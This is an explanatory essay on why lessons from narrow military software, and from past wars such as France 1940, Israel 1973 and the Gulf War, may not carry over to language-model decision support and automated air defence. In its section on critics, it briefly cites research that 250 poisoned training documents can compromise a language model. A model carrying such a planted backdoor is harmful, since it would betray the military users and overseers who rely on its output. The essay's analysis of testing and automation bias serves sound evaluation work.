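# Over-generalising from narrow military AI to more capable systems

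## When a lesson from one system holds for another

Armed forces have used software to support decisions since the 1970s, and for most of that time each program did one job. An air-defence computer classified radar tracks, and later an image-recognition program marked vehicles in drone video. In the 2020s militaries added large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can summarise intelligence, draft plans and operate other software. Commanders, officials and developers judge these newer systems partly by what happened with the older ones, because they often have little other evidence.

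Over-generalising means applying a lesson beyond the cases that support it. Military staff who have seen a program find trucks in the desert may trust it to find them in snow, or may trust a different product because it is also called AI. Soldiers made this mistake long before computers, when they wrote the lessons of one war into the rules for the next. Sceptics of military AI can over-generalise as easily as enthusiasts.

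Those written rules are doctrine, the principles and procedures by which an armed force trains, organises and fights. Jon Lindsay, a Georgia Tech scholar of military technology, notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that doctrine breaks complicated operations down into simpler steps, scripts and templates. One example is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which describes how a commander turns information into action.

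A narrow system is software built for one defined task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm can pick out fixed targets when the operator does not intervene. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, does many tasks that nobody built or tested it for individually. GenAI.mil gives staff across the US defence department access to such models, according to Fudan University's account of a Pentagon press release. An agent is a general-purpose model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. Ask Sage, a platform for US government employees, advertises agents that carry out tasks such as data analysis independently.

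### What a deployment record is evidence of

A deployment record shows how one system performed in one use under particular operating conditions, meaning everything outside the system that affects its results, including terrain, weather, enemy action, traffic and the crew. Test results are limited in the same way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes operational testing as a measure of whether a system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment. If the system, the conditions or the use changes, applying the old result to the new case is a guess that needs its own support.

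A system can change while its name stays the same. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, began with computer vision, as Jon Bateman noted in a Carnegie Endowment discussion. By 2026, US Central Command was using Anthropic's language model, Claude, through the Maven Smart System, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. Years of experience with Maven's object detector provide little evidence about the language model. A weapon's reputation can also outlast the conditions in which it was earned, as with the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

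A change of use is easy to overlook because the machine itself doesn't have to change. Wood and colleagues observe that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets may make the same mistakes equally often. The systems differ in what people do with the output. An error rate that is acceptable to an analyst sorting photographs may be intolerable on a strike list.

### Averages and the mix of conditions

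The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications "over a specific dataset". The last words matter, because overall accuracy is a weighted sum. For each condition, multiply its share of the cases by the accuracy in that condition, then add the results:

overall accuracy = (share of condition 1 × accuracy in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × accuracy in condition 2) + …

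A hypothetical image classifier is right 95% of the time in desert and 30% of the time in snow. If nine images in ten show desert and the rest show snow, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If nine in ten show snow and the rest show desert, the same software's accuracy is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%.

Someone who knows only the 88.5% overall accuracy cannot tell how dangerous it would be to rely on the classifier in snow. Only a tenth of the images are from snow, so the total is compatible with any accuracy on them. The classifier could get every snow image wrong and still reach 88.5% if it got 98.3% of the desert images right. The same caution applies to real headline figures, including the 60% that War on the Rocks gives for Maven's object recognition in 2024.

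Breaking the average down by condition helps only if testers have picked the right conditions, which is difficult with machine learning. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they know to look there. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that no comparable theory exists for most learned models. Poor results may be scattered across the whole range of inputs, with no clear boundary. Common test designs measure selected points and assume that performance varies smoothly between them, which makes a learned model look more predictable than it is. The department therefore wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately, by searching for failures between the points of the ordinary test plan.

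### Distribution shift

The move from desert to snow is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. In the example, only the mix of conditions changes, and accuracy within each condition stays the same. In practice, accuracy within a condition can also fall, for instance when the enemy covers its trucks with netting. Some conditions will have no score because nobody tested them.

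Enemies cause such shifts on purpose. Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas wrote that programmers of fire-control software have to make assumptions about the characteristics of the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. Training data can also be lopsided without any enemy effort. Wood and colleagues point out that maintenance software may learn too little about catastrophic failures, because a crash often destroys the data along with the aircraft.

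In the same survey, Wood and colleagues question whether the Cheongeom missile's developers trained its algorithm on enough data. The developers used more than 800,000 frames, which would fill less than ten hours at cinema speed. The count alone cannot settle the question, because carefully chosen stills from many seasons and landscapes would be far more useful than the same number of frames from one firing range, and the published figure does not distinguish between the two.

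US testing policy addresses distribution shift. The Pentagon's manual requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data, and a plan for detecting changes in design or environment that may call for new tests. These measures protect best against shifts that someone has anticipated.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each use and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

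(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is weaker assurance than a perfect record might seem to give, since a rate of 1% would mean about 100 failures in the next 10,000 uses.

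The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If 270 of the 300 uses took place in desert and 30 in snow, the snow trials support a weaker bound of about 10%. Without any snow trials, there is no bound for snow. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns generally that black-box AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". A software update resets *n* to zero unless engineers can show that it doesn't change the relevant behaviour. A new use may also change what counts as a failure.

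The assumption that trials are independent is hard to meet in war. Three hundred interceptions on one clear afternoon, all against the same model of drone, provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because they share so many conditions. Failures also have to be noticed, and a missile that strikes the wrong building may be logged as a success if nobody checks afterwards.

### The people who check

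Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* describes it as trusting a fast and confident system over a slow and sceptical human. It matters for deployment records because much military AI is decision-support software, which recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. The software's record in service therefore reflects how the person and the machine perform together.

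Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and an analyst catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. If months of good results, which depended partly on his checking, persuade the analyst to check less and he catches only 2, then 8 get through, even though the software is as accurate as before. Time pressure adds to the problem. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of a campaign, commanders are working through their prepared target list and start asking how fast their staff can generate more targets.

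The presence of a human reviewer is weak evidence that review takes place. It is more useful to measure whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, as testers are asked to do in the Pentagon's manual.

### How general-purpose models differ

War on the Rocks contrasts older, narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. This slightly overstates the difference, since the guidebook on AI-enabled systems notes that some machine-learning systems keep learning during operation. But the difference is still large, and it makes the past performance of narrow systems weaker evidence of how generative models will perform.

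When a system can do many tasks, the weighted sum has to cover tasks as well as conditions, and nobody can list the tasks in advance. The Department of Defense notes in that guidebook that people often use generative models for purposes quite different from those they were trained for. Its example is ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, which somewhat surprised the developers. Testers must therefore learn both how well a model does the task at hand and which other tasks it can be relied on to do, because a good record at summarising reports doesn't show how well it would rank targets.

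Developers also replace these models every few months, and the count of trials starts again from zero with each new model. This applies to bad results as much as good ones. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models fabricated answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those figures describe only the versions tested. A critic who applies them to a later model makes the same unsupported inference as an officer who assumes that this year's version is safe because last year's was.

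An image classifier typically draws a box and prints a confidence score, while a language model writes an articulate recommendation with precise coordinates and a priority for each target. The wording may be just as assured when the content is wrong, and War on the Rocks warns that such output invites excessive deference. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper about language models, told Defense One that using them also "washes away signals about who the author is", which readers need when they weigh a piece of information.

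### From commerce to war

Lindsay argues that success in offices and consumer products, the source of much of the public's confidence in these models, is a poor guide to war. His reasons concern institutions more than algorithms. Machine learning makes prediction easier. Prediction here means filling in missing information of any kind, such as tomorrow's weather, the label for an image or the translation of a sentence. A decision also needs good data to predict from and a judgement about which outcomes are worth having. For example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet.

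In business, shared standards, enforceable contracts and settled routines supply much of the data and keep the goals fairly clear. A ride-sharing company can automate routes and billing because it has standard maps, records of past trips and an agreed aim. In war, the enemy deceives, events are rare, and governments and services disagree about their goals. Lindsay examines eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, including clear feedback, large sets of paired inputs and outputs, and a pattern that does not change quickly. He finds that war complicates all eight. Tolerance for error seems the easiest condition to meet, but even that fails in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

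Lindsay expects military AI to work where military life most resembles civilian administration, in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He wrote before the 2026 Iran campaign, in which, by War on the Rocks' account, Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That number is good evidence that a military can produce target lists very quickly with a language model, but it is no evidence of how many targets were correct, so it does not refute his view. In The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, Lindsay says such use depends on extensive infrastructure, skilled personnel and decades of investment. If he is right, a force that buys the same model without those things should not expect the same results.

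### Refusing to learn, and criticising "AI"

The opposite error is to dismiss a relevant record because the new system is different. A force that does this will repeat failures that had little to do with the old system's design. A lesson carries over when the cause of the earlier result is still present. Parnas's dismissal of AI concerned the expert systems and rule-based programs of the 1980s, and it does not carry over to neural networks. His objection that nobody could test a missile-defence system under realistic conditions before its first use still holds, because the problem comes from the nature of nuclear war and better software does not solve it. Automation bias also carries over, because it comes from the people using the system, and a ministry will not remove it by changing suppliers.

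In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues argue that critics also over-generalise, since a criticism of one type of military system need not apply to another. Clearview AI's facial recognition, which the company has offered to Ukraine, raises the problem of bias by appearance. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, barely raises this problem, though a poorly trained version might flag a harmless local expression as suspect. GAMECHANGER, a search tool for US defence policy, uses a language model mainly to find documents, so it avoids many of the problems of models that compose text. The paper recommends naming the type of system and dropping the word "AI" wherever possible.

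That is good advice, but naming the type is not enough. Wood and colleagues concede that the context of deployment usually matters more than the system does to whether a use is permissible, but they leave context out of the survey for reasons of length. Their treatment of language models also shows how hard the advice is to follow. They apply all the general problems of such models to office assistants like Ask Sage. They also cite research in which 250 pieces of poisoned training data were enough to compromise a system, and conclude that virtually all language models are likely to be at risk. They may well be right, because developers train nearly all of these models partly on text from the public internet. But the conclusion is still a generalisation, and it depends on the models sharing that source of training data.

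A strike in the Iran war shows how quickly people can overlook the question of cause. On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 168 people. A group of Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether Maven had played a part. GZERO Media reports that further investigations found outdated intelligence was the likely cause. The request was reasonable, and software that processed the old intelligence may still have contributed. But until someone establishes that it did, the strike is not evidence for or against AI targeting.

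## Military doctrines that did not fit the next war, 1918 to 2008

France in 1918, Israel in 1967 and the United States in 1991 each won a war and then built doctrine around how they had won. The French doctrine failed in 1940, and the Israeli one nearly failed in 1973. American ideas drawn from 1991 led to no comparable disaster, but in 2008 a senior general banned one of the best known from his command's work. Each victory had depended partly on how the enemy fought, and the people who wrote the doctrine expected later enemies to fight in much the same way.

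### France, 1918 to 1940

France won the First World War but was exhausted by it. More than 4% of its people had died and it carried a debt of 34 billion francs, according to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*. Four years of machine guns and heavy artillery had persuaded French officers that modern firepower favoured the defender. In 1918 they had also learned to attack despite it, by massing guns to prepare each advance and halting the infantry before it moved beyond the guns' range.

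These habits became the "methodical battle". According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, senior commanders kept tight control, artillery fired in mass, and infantry advanced in short bounds behind heavy tanks only when success looked almost certain. The method suited the French army because its conscripts in the 1920s and early 1930s served for a single year, and men with so little training could follow detailed orders more easily than they could improvise.

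French planners assumed that the next war would look like the last stages of the previous one, according to History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a review of Robert Doughty's book on French doctrine. The War Department's *The German Armored Army*, an American study from the Second World War, points out that the armistice stopped the fighting before it could turn into a war of movement. French officers, who knew a great deal about the war up to that point, had not seen how it might have developed.

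By 1940 attacks moved faster, because German armoured divisions used aircraft for much of the work of heavy artillery and did not wait for the guns to catch up. The French had had a warning of this in 1938. *Strategic Thinking* (Kiesling, 2010) describes a map exercise that General Prételat, who commanded the army holding the Sedan sector, ran that year. In the exercise, German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, aircraft cut the railways that French reserves needed, and the attackers were across the Meuse after 60 hours. The real crossing two years later took 57 hours. In his report on the exercise, Prételat asked Paris for one more infantry division, some ammunition, medical units and a gas decontamination company.

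On 15 May 1940 the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told the war minister, Édouard Daladier, that German tanks had broken through. Daladier answered, "Then you must counterattack at once, like 1918!" (Intersec, 2024). Gamelin said he had no reserves. France signed an armistice the following month.

Some historians deny that France lost in 1940 because it had prepared for the previous war. According to Intersec, Gamelin had no reserve because he had sent it forward before he knew where the main German attack would come, which French doctrine told him not to do. Had he followed that supposedly outdated doctrine, he would still have had troops for a counterattack. France had also bought new weapons. *France in the Age of Total War* describes how the Popular Front government of the later 1930s modernised the air force and paid for one of the largest tank forces in the world, while the military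 leadership had no coherent idea of how the services should work together. Other accounts put the blame outside the army. The historian J. C. Cairns, cited by HistoryNet, lists scheming politicians and a divided people among the common pictures of 1940.

These objections weaken the familiar story but don't refute it. A reserve moving at the pace of 1918 might have arrived too late anyway, and Prételat's exercise had suggested that German aircraft would strand it on the railways. The methodical battle was probably one of several causes of the defeat, but we can't know how much it contributed because we can't observe how 1940 would have gone with the reserve in place.

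### Israel, 1967 to 1973

In June 1967 Israel had about 1,000 tanks and 275 combat aircraft against an Arab coalition with nearly twice as many of each. Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and armoured brigades then crossed the Sinai desert with little or no infantry. The war lasted six days and 983 Israelis died. These figures come from *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, George Gawrych's 1996 study for the US Army's staff college, which attributes Israel's later troubles to the size of this victory.

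Israel's commanders concluded that intelligence, aircraft and tanks won wars. By 1973 the air force received more than half of the defence budget. The general staff converted several infantry brigades to armour and left the remaining mechanised infantry to mop up behind the tanks. It gave artillery little attention because it expected aircraft to serve as "flying artillery". The head of military intelligence promised 48 hours' warning of any attack, enough time to call up reserves and win control of the air. The plan was efficient, but tanks could do without artillery only if aircraft replaced it, and aircraft could do so only if the warning came and they won control of the air.

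Egypt had also studied the 1967 war. Its pilots flew about 70 hours a year and Israel's about 200, so Egyptian commanders knew they would lose in the air. Israeli intelligence inferred that Egypt would not attack until it could challenge the Israeli air force, which was still some years off. That inference was reasonable for a war to retake all of Sinai, and Egypt's own war minister wanted to wait for the same reason. President Anwar Sadat dismissed him and planned a smaller war. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank and inflict enough losses to get Israel and the United States to negotiate. Muhammad Heikal, a confidant of Sadat's predecessor, had outlined such a limited battle in a Cairo newspaper in 1969.

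For this kind of war Egypt did not need an air force equal to Israel's. Infantry with guided anti-tank missiles could hold the far bank, and more than 200 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, by Army Aviation's count, could cover them. Brant's *Battlefield Air Interdiction in the 1973 Middle East War* explains that the Arab states built their air defences to deny Israel its strongest and most flexible weapon.

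Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, having hidden their intentions long enough that Israel did not get the warning it had been promised. Two days later, Israeli tanks counterattacked near the canal with too little infantry and artillery, and failed. Israeli aircraft could not make up for the shortage of artillery because they were trying to survive the missile batteries.

The fighting that followed suggests that the lesson of 1967 was more incomplete than wrong. On 14 October 1973 Egyptian tanks pushed deeper into Sinai, and the attack failed badly. Israeli troops began crossing the Suez Canal the next night. Once the Egyptians had moved into open desert, some of the conditions of 1967 returned, and Israeli tanks and aircraft again did much of what their commanders had expected. Egypt had bought its anti-aircraft missiles because it, too, believed the Israeli air force could decide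 a war.

### The Gulf War and the battle of 73 Easting

Gawrych wrote his history partly to warn Americans, who he thought had come to expect quick victories with few casualties after 1991. That year a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand in less than six weeks and lost about 240 people. Stephen Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. The most accurate published forecast of coalition losses had been too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

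Many analysts took the result of the Gulf War as proof of a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision strikes and control of information would replace battles between armoured forces. *A Less than Splendid Little War*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that American generals presented the war as a model for the future. China's army, which had only watched, also came to believe in the revolution and paid less attention to the coalition's training, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). Later wars did little to weaken this belief. In *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, Malkasian finds that Americans still gave air power most of the credit in Bosnia and Kosovo, although substantial local ground forces fought in both wars.

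Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, thought they had misread the war. Air power had not removed the opposition, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. Superior tanks did not fully explain the coalition's low losses either. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s models without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in modern M1A1 tanks nearly always lost mock battles to a skilled opponent with simulated T-72s, the tank of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. Iraqi incompetence was not unusual enough to explain the low losses, since the British had faced a poorly led Italian army in North Africa in 1941 and suffered a loss rate at least ten times the coalition's.

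His own explanation was that advanced technology and the gap in skill each made the other far more effective. He tested this on a battle that researchers had reconstructed in unusual detail by surveying the ground and interviewing participants soon after the fighting. On 26 February 1991, three troops of American cavalry ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the whole battle, and Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle.

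The Iraqis made two especially important mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the mounds revealed the tanks' positions without stopping shells. Their forward observers failed to report the American approach. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to shelter away from their vehicles, and some mistook the first American shells for another air raid.

Biddle reran the battle in Janus, an Army combat simulation, with these mistakes corrected and parts of the American advantage removed. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

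| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning and poor positions, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | No warning and poor positions | 16 |
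| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | No warning and poor positions | 40 |
| Both, but with a badly spread-out attack | No warning and poor positions | more than 25 |

In the simulation, digging in properly raised American losses from 2 vehicles to 5 when the Iraqis had no warning, and from 2 to almost 50 when they did. If the causes simply added up, the increase would have been the same in both cases. Biddle did not fit an equation, but the relationship is more like multiplication than addition. For example, thermal sights let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis in the sandstorm, but this advantage is of little use against a properly dug-in tank, which stays below ground level until the two sides are close enough for its own crew to see the enemy.

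This is why nobody can project the 1991 result onto future wars from the technology alone. Only the first row of the table comes from the real war. A planner who credits American equipment for keeping losses to two will expect something similar next time, but with the same equipment and the same American skill, the simulated losses range from 2 to almost 50. Biddle thought the United States could win with as few losses again, even outside the desert, if the next enemy was as unskilled as Iraq. But since no country chooses how skilled its enemies are, he expected results to vary more widely as weapons improved. He therefore warned against cutting training to pay for new equipment.

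The same table also supports the opposing argument. American losses jumped only when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, and the simulated Iraqis were assumed to do everything else as well as American troops would, which few armies could. If a single serious error is enough for disaster, an army with the technology might beat most real opponents with few losses. Biddle replied that armies as poor as Iraq's were probably too rare to make 1991 the normal pattern, but the simulation cannot show how rare they are. Its results also depend on what its programmers assumed about sights, armour and hidden tanks. Biddle acknowledged that simulation is not reality, so he also relied on the Marines' experience and the mock battles.

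Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers four analysts who disputed his reading of the war. One of them, Daryl Press, held that either skill or technology alone would have been enough for the coalition to win easily. Press pointed to the battle of Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the M1 tank's armour made Iraqi skill irrelevant. Biddle objected that the Marines at Burqan had mostly been defending, which is easier than storming prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, 76 Iraqi tanks firing at point-blank range had scored at most 11 hits, so the battle was a poor test of how the M1 would fare against skilled defenders. Press may well be right that one advantage would have been enough for an easy win, but that is compatible with Biddle's claim that the coalition would then have suffered more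 deaths.

### Effects-based operations

Effects-based operations was a method of planning backwards from a result. Staff decided what they wanted the enemy to do or be unable to do, then looked for actions that would bring it about, rather than listing enemy equipment to destroy. For example, cutting the power to a radar network might work as well as bombing every radar. The forum post *What is Secretary of Defense James Mattis' current position on effects* traces the method partly to the ideas of John Warden, which the coalition had used in Desert Storm. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, many of its supporters believed that operations from the Gulf to the Balkans and Afghanistan had proved it.

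US Joint Forces Command, which prepared the services to fight together, added two elaborate methods for analysing an enemy's whole society as a set of connected systems. Planners were now trying to predict a different kind of thing. Engineers can estimate how a substation failure will affect an electricity grid, but they cannot say with similar confidence how a militia or a government will respond to bombing.

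Israel tried a version of the idea against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. Its supporters in the Israeli forces came to believe that precision air attacks could completely immobilise an enemy and leave little for ground troops to do, according to a US Army study cited in 2008 by James Mattis, the head of Joint Forces Command. Thousands of Israeli officers could not understand the vocabulary of the orders they received. Israel's forces performed poorly, and Hezbollah went on fighting.

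In August 2008 Mattis ordered his command to stop using the concept of effects-based operations. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argues that it required impossible knowledge of the enemy and promised a predictability that war does not allow. He still saw a use for it against "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where planners can measure the effect of an attack. He thus limited the lesson of 1991 to the kinds of targets that had supported it.

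Mattis also warned that what works or fails in one theatre may not do so in another. That caution applies to his use of Lebanon, where by his own account the concept was only one of several reasons for the poor performance. The air force's supporters defended the concept. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) maintains that the original version was sound and that others had applied it badly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* says that Joint Forces Command added the two analytical methods over the air force's objections. If so, the poor results in American exercises are evidence about the whole package and cannot show whether the simpler idea would have done better. The two sides also disagreed about Desert Storm in 1991. Mattis counted it among the operations in which precision strikes alone had proved ineffective, while Air & Space Forces Magazine called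 effects-based operations wildly successful there.

### The Pentomic divisions

An army can also go wrong by planning for a kind of war that nobody has fought. In the 1950s the US Army expected small nuclear weapons to decide the next land war. It broke up its traditional regiments and formed "Pentomic" divisions (from "penta" and "atomic"), each with five "battle groups" that could spread out to survive a nuclear strike and still fight.

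The expected war never came. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer who now works for an advocacy group, writes in *The Case for Caution* (2025) that the weapons proved politically unusable, the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat, and scattered command posts could not direct them properly. Plummer says the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions.

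France in 1940 at least relied on methods that had once worked. The Pentomic planners had no record of ground combat under nuclear fire, and they gave too little weight to the conventional war that the Army had just fought in Korea. Plummer groups the Gulf War's supposed revolution with the Pentomic plan, along with Future Combat Systems, a plan of the early 2000s for partly unmanned formations that the Army cancelled after spending tens of billions of dollars. A force that relies on an old victory needs to ask which causes of that victory are still present, whereas one that relies on a forecast needs to test the new equipment before reorganising around it.

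### Why armies over-learn

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, gave an influential explanation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people learn most from events that they lived through, that came early in their careers, and that had large consequences for them or their country. None of this makes an event a better guide to the future. An officer who survived Verdun might be deeply marked by it, but he had still seen only one war. Jervis also argued that people attend more to what happened than to why, so they repeat a successful policy without checking whether the reasons for its success still hold.

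In the foreword to Gawrych's history, Colonel Jerry Morelock observes that defeated armies tend to reform more readily than victorious ones, and he cites France after 1763, the United States after Vietnam and Egypt after 1967 as examples. Television made the Gulf War vivid even to distant viewers, who saw Patriot missiles appear to intercept Iraqi rockets. Joseph Collins (1992) predicted that policymakers would draw lessons from Desert Storm, as they had from Munich and Vietnam.

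In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May found that American officials tended to seize on the first parallel that came to mind, without looking for others or asking how the cases differed. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam. He concluded that officials used analogies to work out what kind of problem they faced and which policies might succeed, not merely to justify decisions they had already made. Supporters of intervention looked to Korea, while George Ball, an official who dissented, looked to the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. Khong argued that people chose parallels for their superficial similarities and kept them despite contrary evidence.

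The fall of France has become one of these parallels, used to argue both for new military ideas and against them. Biddle reports that advocates of the revolution in military affairs warned of a new 1940 if the United States kept its old doctrine. Effects-based operations came out of the same enthusiasm, and Mattis called them an intellectual "Maginot Line", after the French border fortifications.

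Barry Posen focused on organisations more than individual minds. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, he argued that armed services prefer doctrines that protect their budgets, independence and routines. In his view, the services rarely change doctrine much without a defeat or pressure from civilian leaders, who tend to step in when the threat from abroad grows. The dispute over effects-based operations fits his argument well. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, traditionalists saw the concept as a threat to the ground forces' budgets and dominance, though the magazine is for air force supporters and has its own interest in that explanation.

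Kiesling doubts that France's problem was a false lesson. In her view, the high command avoided questions it could not answer, and officers concentrated on the daily tasks for which their superiors praised or punished them. She finds the same behaviour in 1911, before any French officer had seen the Western Front. General Victor Michel proposed a plan to meet a deep German advance through Belgium, and his colleagues rejected it unanimously, one of them saying there was nothing to consider. If Kiesling is right, a more careful study of 1918 would not have saved France in 1940, because its generals would have needed a workable alternative before they could admit that the existing plan was in danger.

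### Failures, successes and slow learners

Three cases picked because they went badly cannot show how often old lessons mislead. Suppose that 80 armies out of 100 follow the methods of their last war and 20 do not, and that a fifth of each group loses the next war. A historian who studies only the 20 losers will find that 16 of them followed the old methods, although doing so made no difference to the result.

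Military education encourages this mistake. Kiesling recalls that the courses where she learned her subject amounted to a crusade to identify strategic errors, and Plummer bases his advice on what he calls a graveyard of defence revolutions. Armies that kept an old doctrine and did well attract less attention, though Morelock concedes that a victor's inertia may sometimes be exactly what is needed.

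Lessons from one war can also be useful in a later one. The US Army studied the 1973 war closely, and the study influenced AirLand Battle, the doctrine it developed over the following decade. Plummer considers AirLand Battle arguably one of the most successful doctrinal changes in modern American history, although he thinks its assumptions suited only one theatre. The force that won with so few casualties in 1991 had trained under this doctrine. That doesn't prove the doctrine caused the victory, for the reasons Biddle gave, but it counts against any rule that armies should ignore earlier wars.

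Some forces are too slow to adopt technology that works. In *AI on the Frontline*, Sarah Kreps (2025) gives the examples of early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both worked, but long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept them in trials or minor roles for years. The harm from such a delay is harder to see than a defeat like that of 1940, because it consists of missions that failed or never took place while a better weapon was available. Kreps sees AI moving much faster, from research to combat in months, which leaves crews less time to practise what they will do when it fails.

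## Automated air defence: Patriot and Aegis, 1988 to 2005

The Patriot missile system, used in Saudi Arabia and Israel in 1991, was one of the first American weapons that could pick a target and fire without a human command. Aegis, a combat system for US Navy warships, could do the same. Crews supervised both systems and could overrule them. In 1988 an Aegis crew shot down an airliner. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. Each time, conditions differed from those the system was mainly designed for or its crew was mainly trained for.

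### From search to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a van where a small crew runs the engagement. The radar scans the sky with pulses, and a computer joins successive echoes from the same object into a track showing its altitude, speed and direction. The computer uses the track to classify the object as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile (which follows a high arc to its target) or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radars).

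The computer also has to identify whose object it is. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it uses the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The computer then ranks the threats. After launch, the interceptor flies towards the point where it is predicted to meet the target, takes corrections by radio and uses its own radar for the final approach, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

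John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, compares the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes fit neighbouring steps on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At step five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at step six it acts unless the operator objects in time. The steps are close, but they give the crew very different jobs. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to consider each target before the system acts. In automatic mode the crew watches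 a screen and has to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene within seconds. Hawley and his co-authors cite research showing that even motivated operators struggle to keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic was adapted from that of Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower, in airspace that it may share with friendly aircraft.

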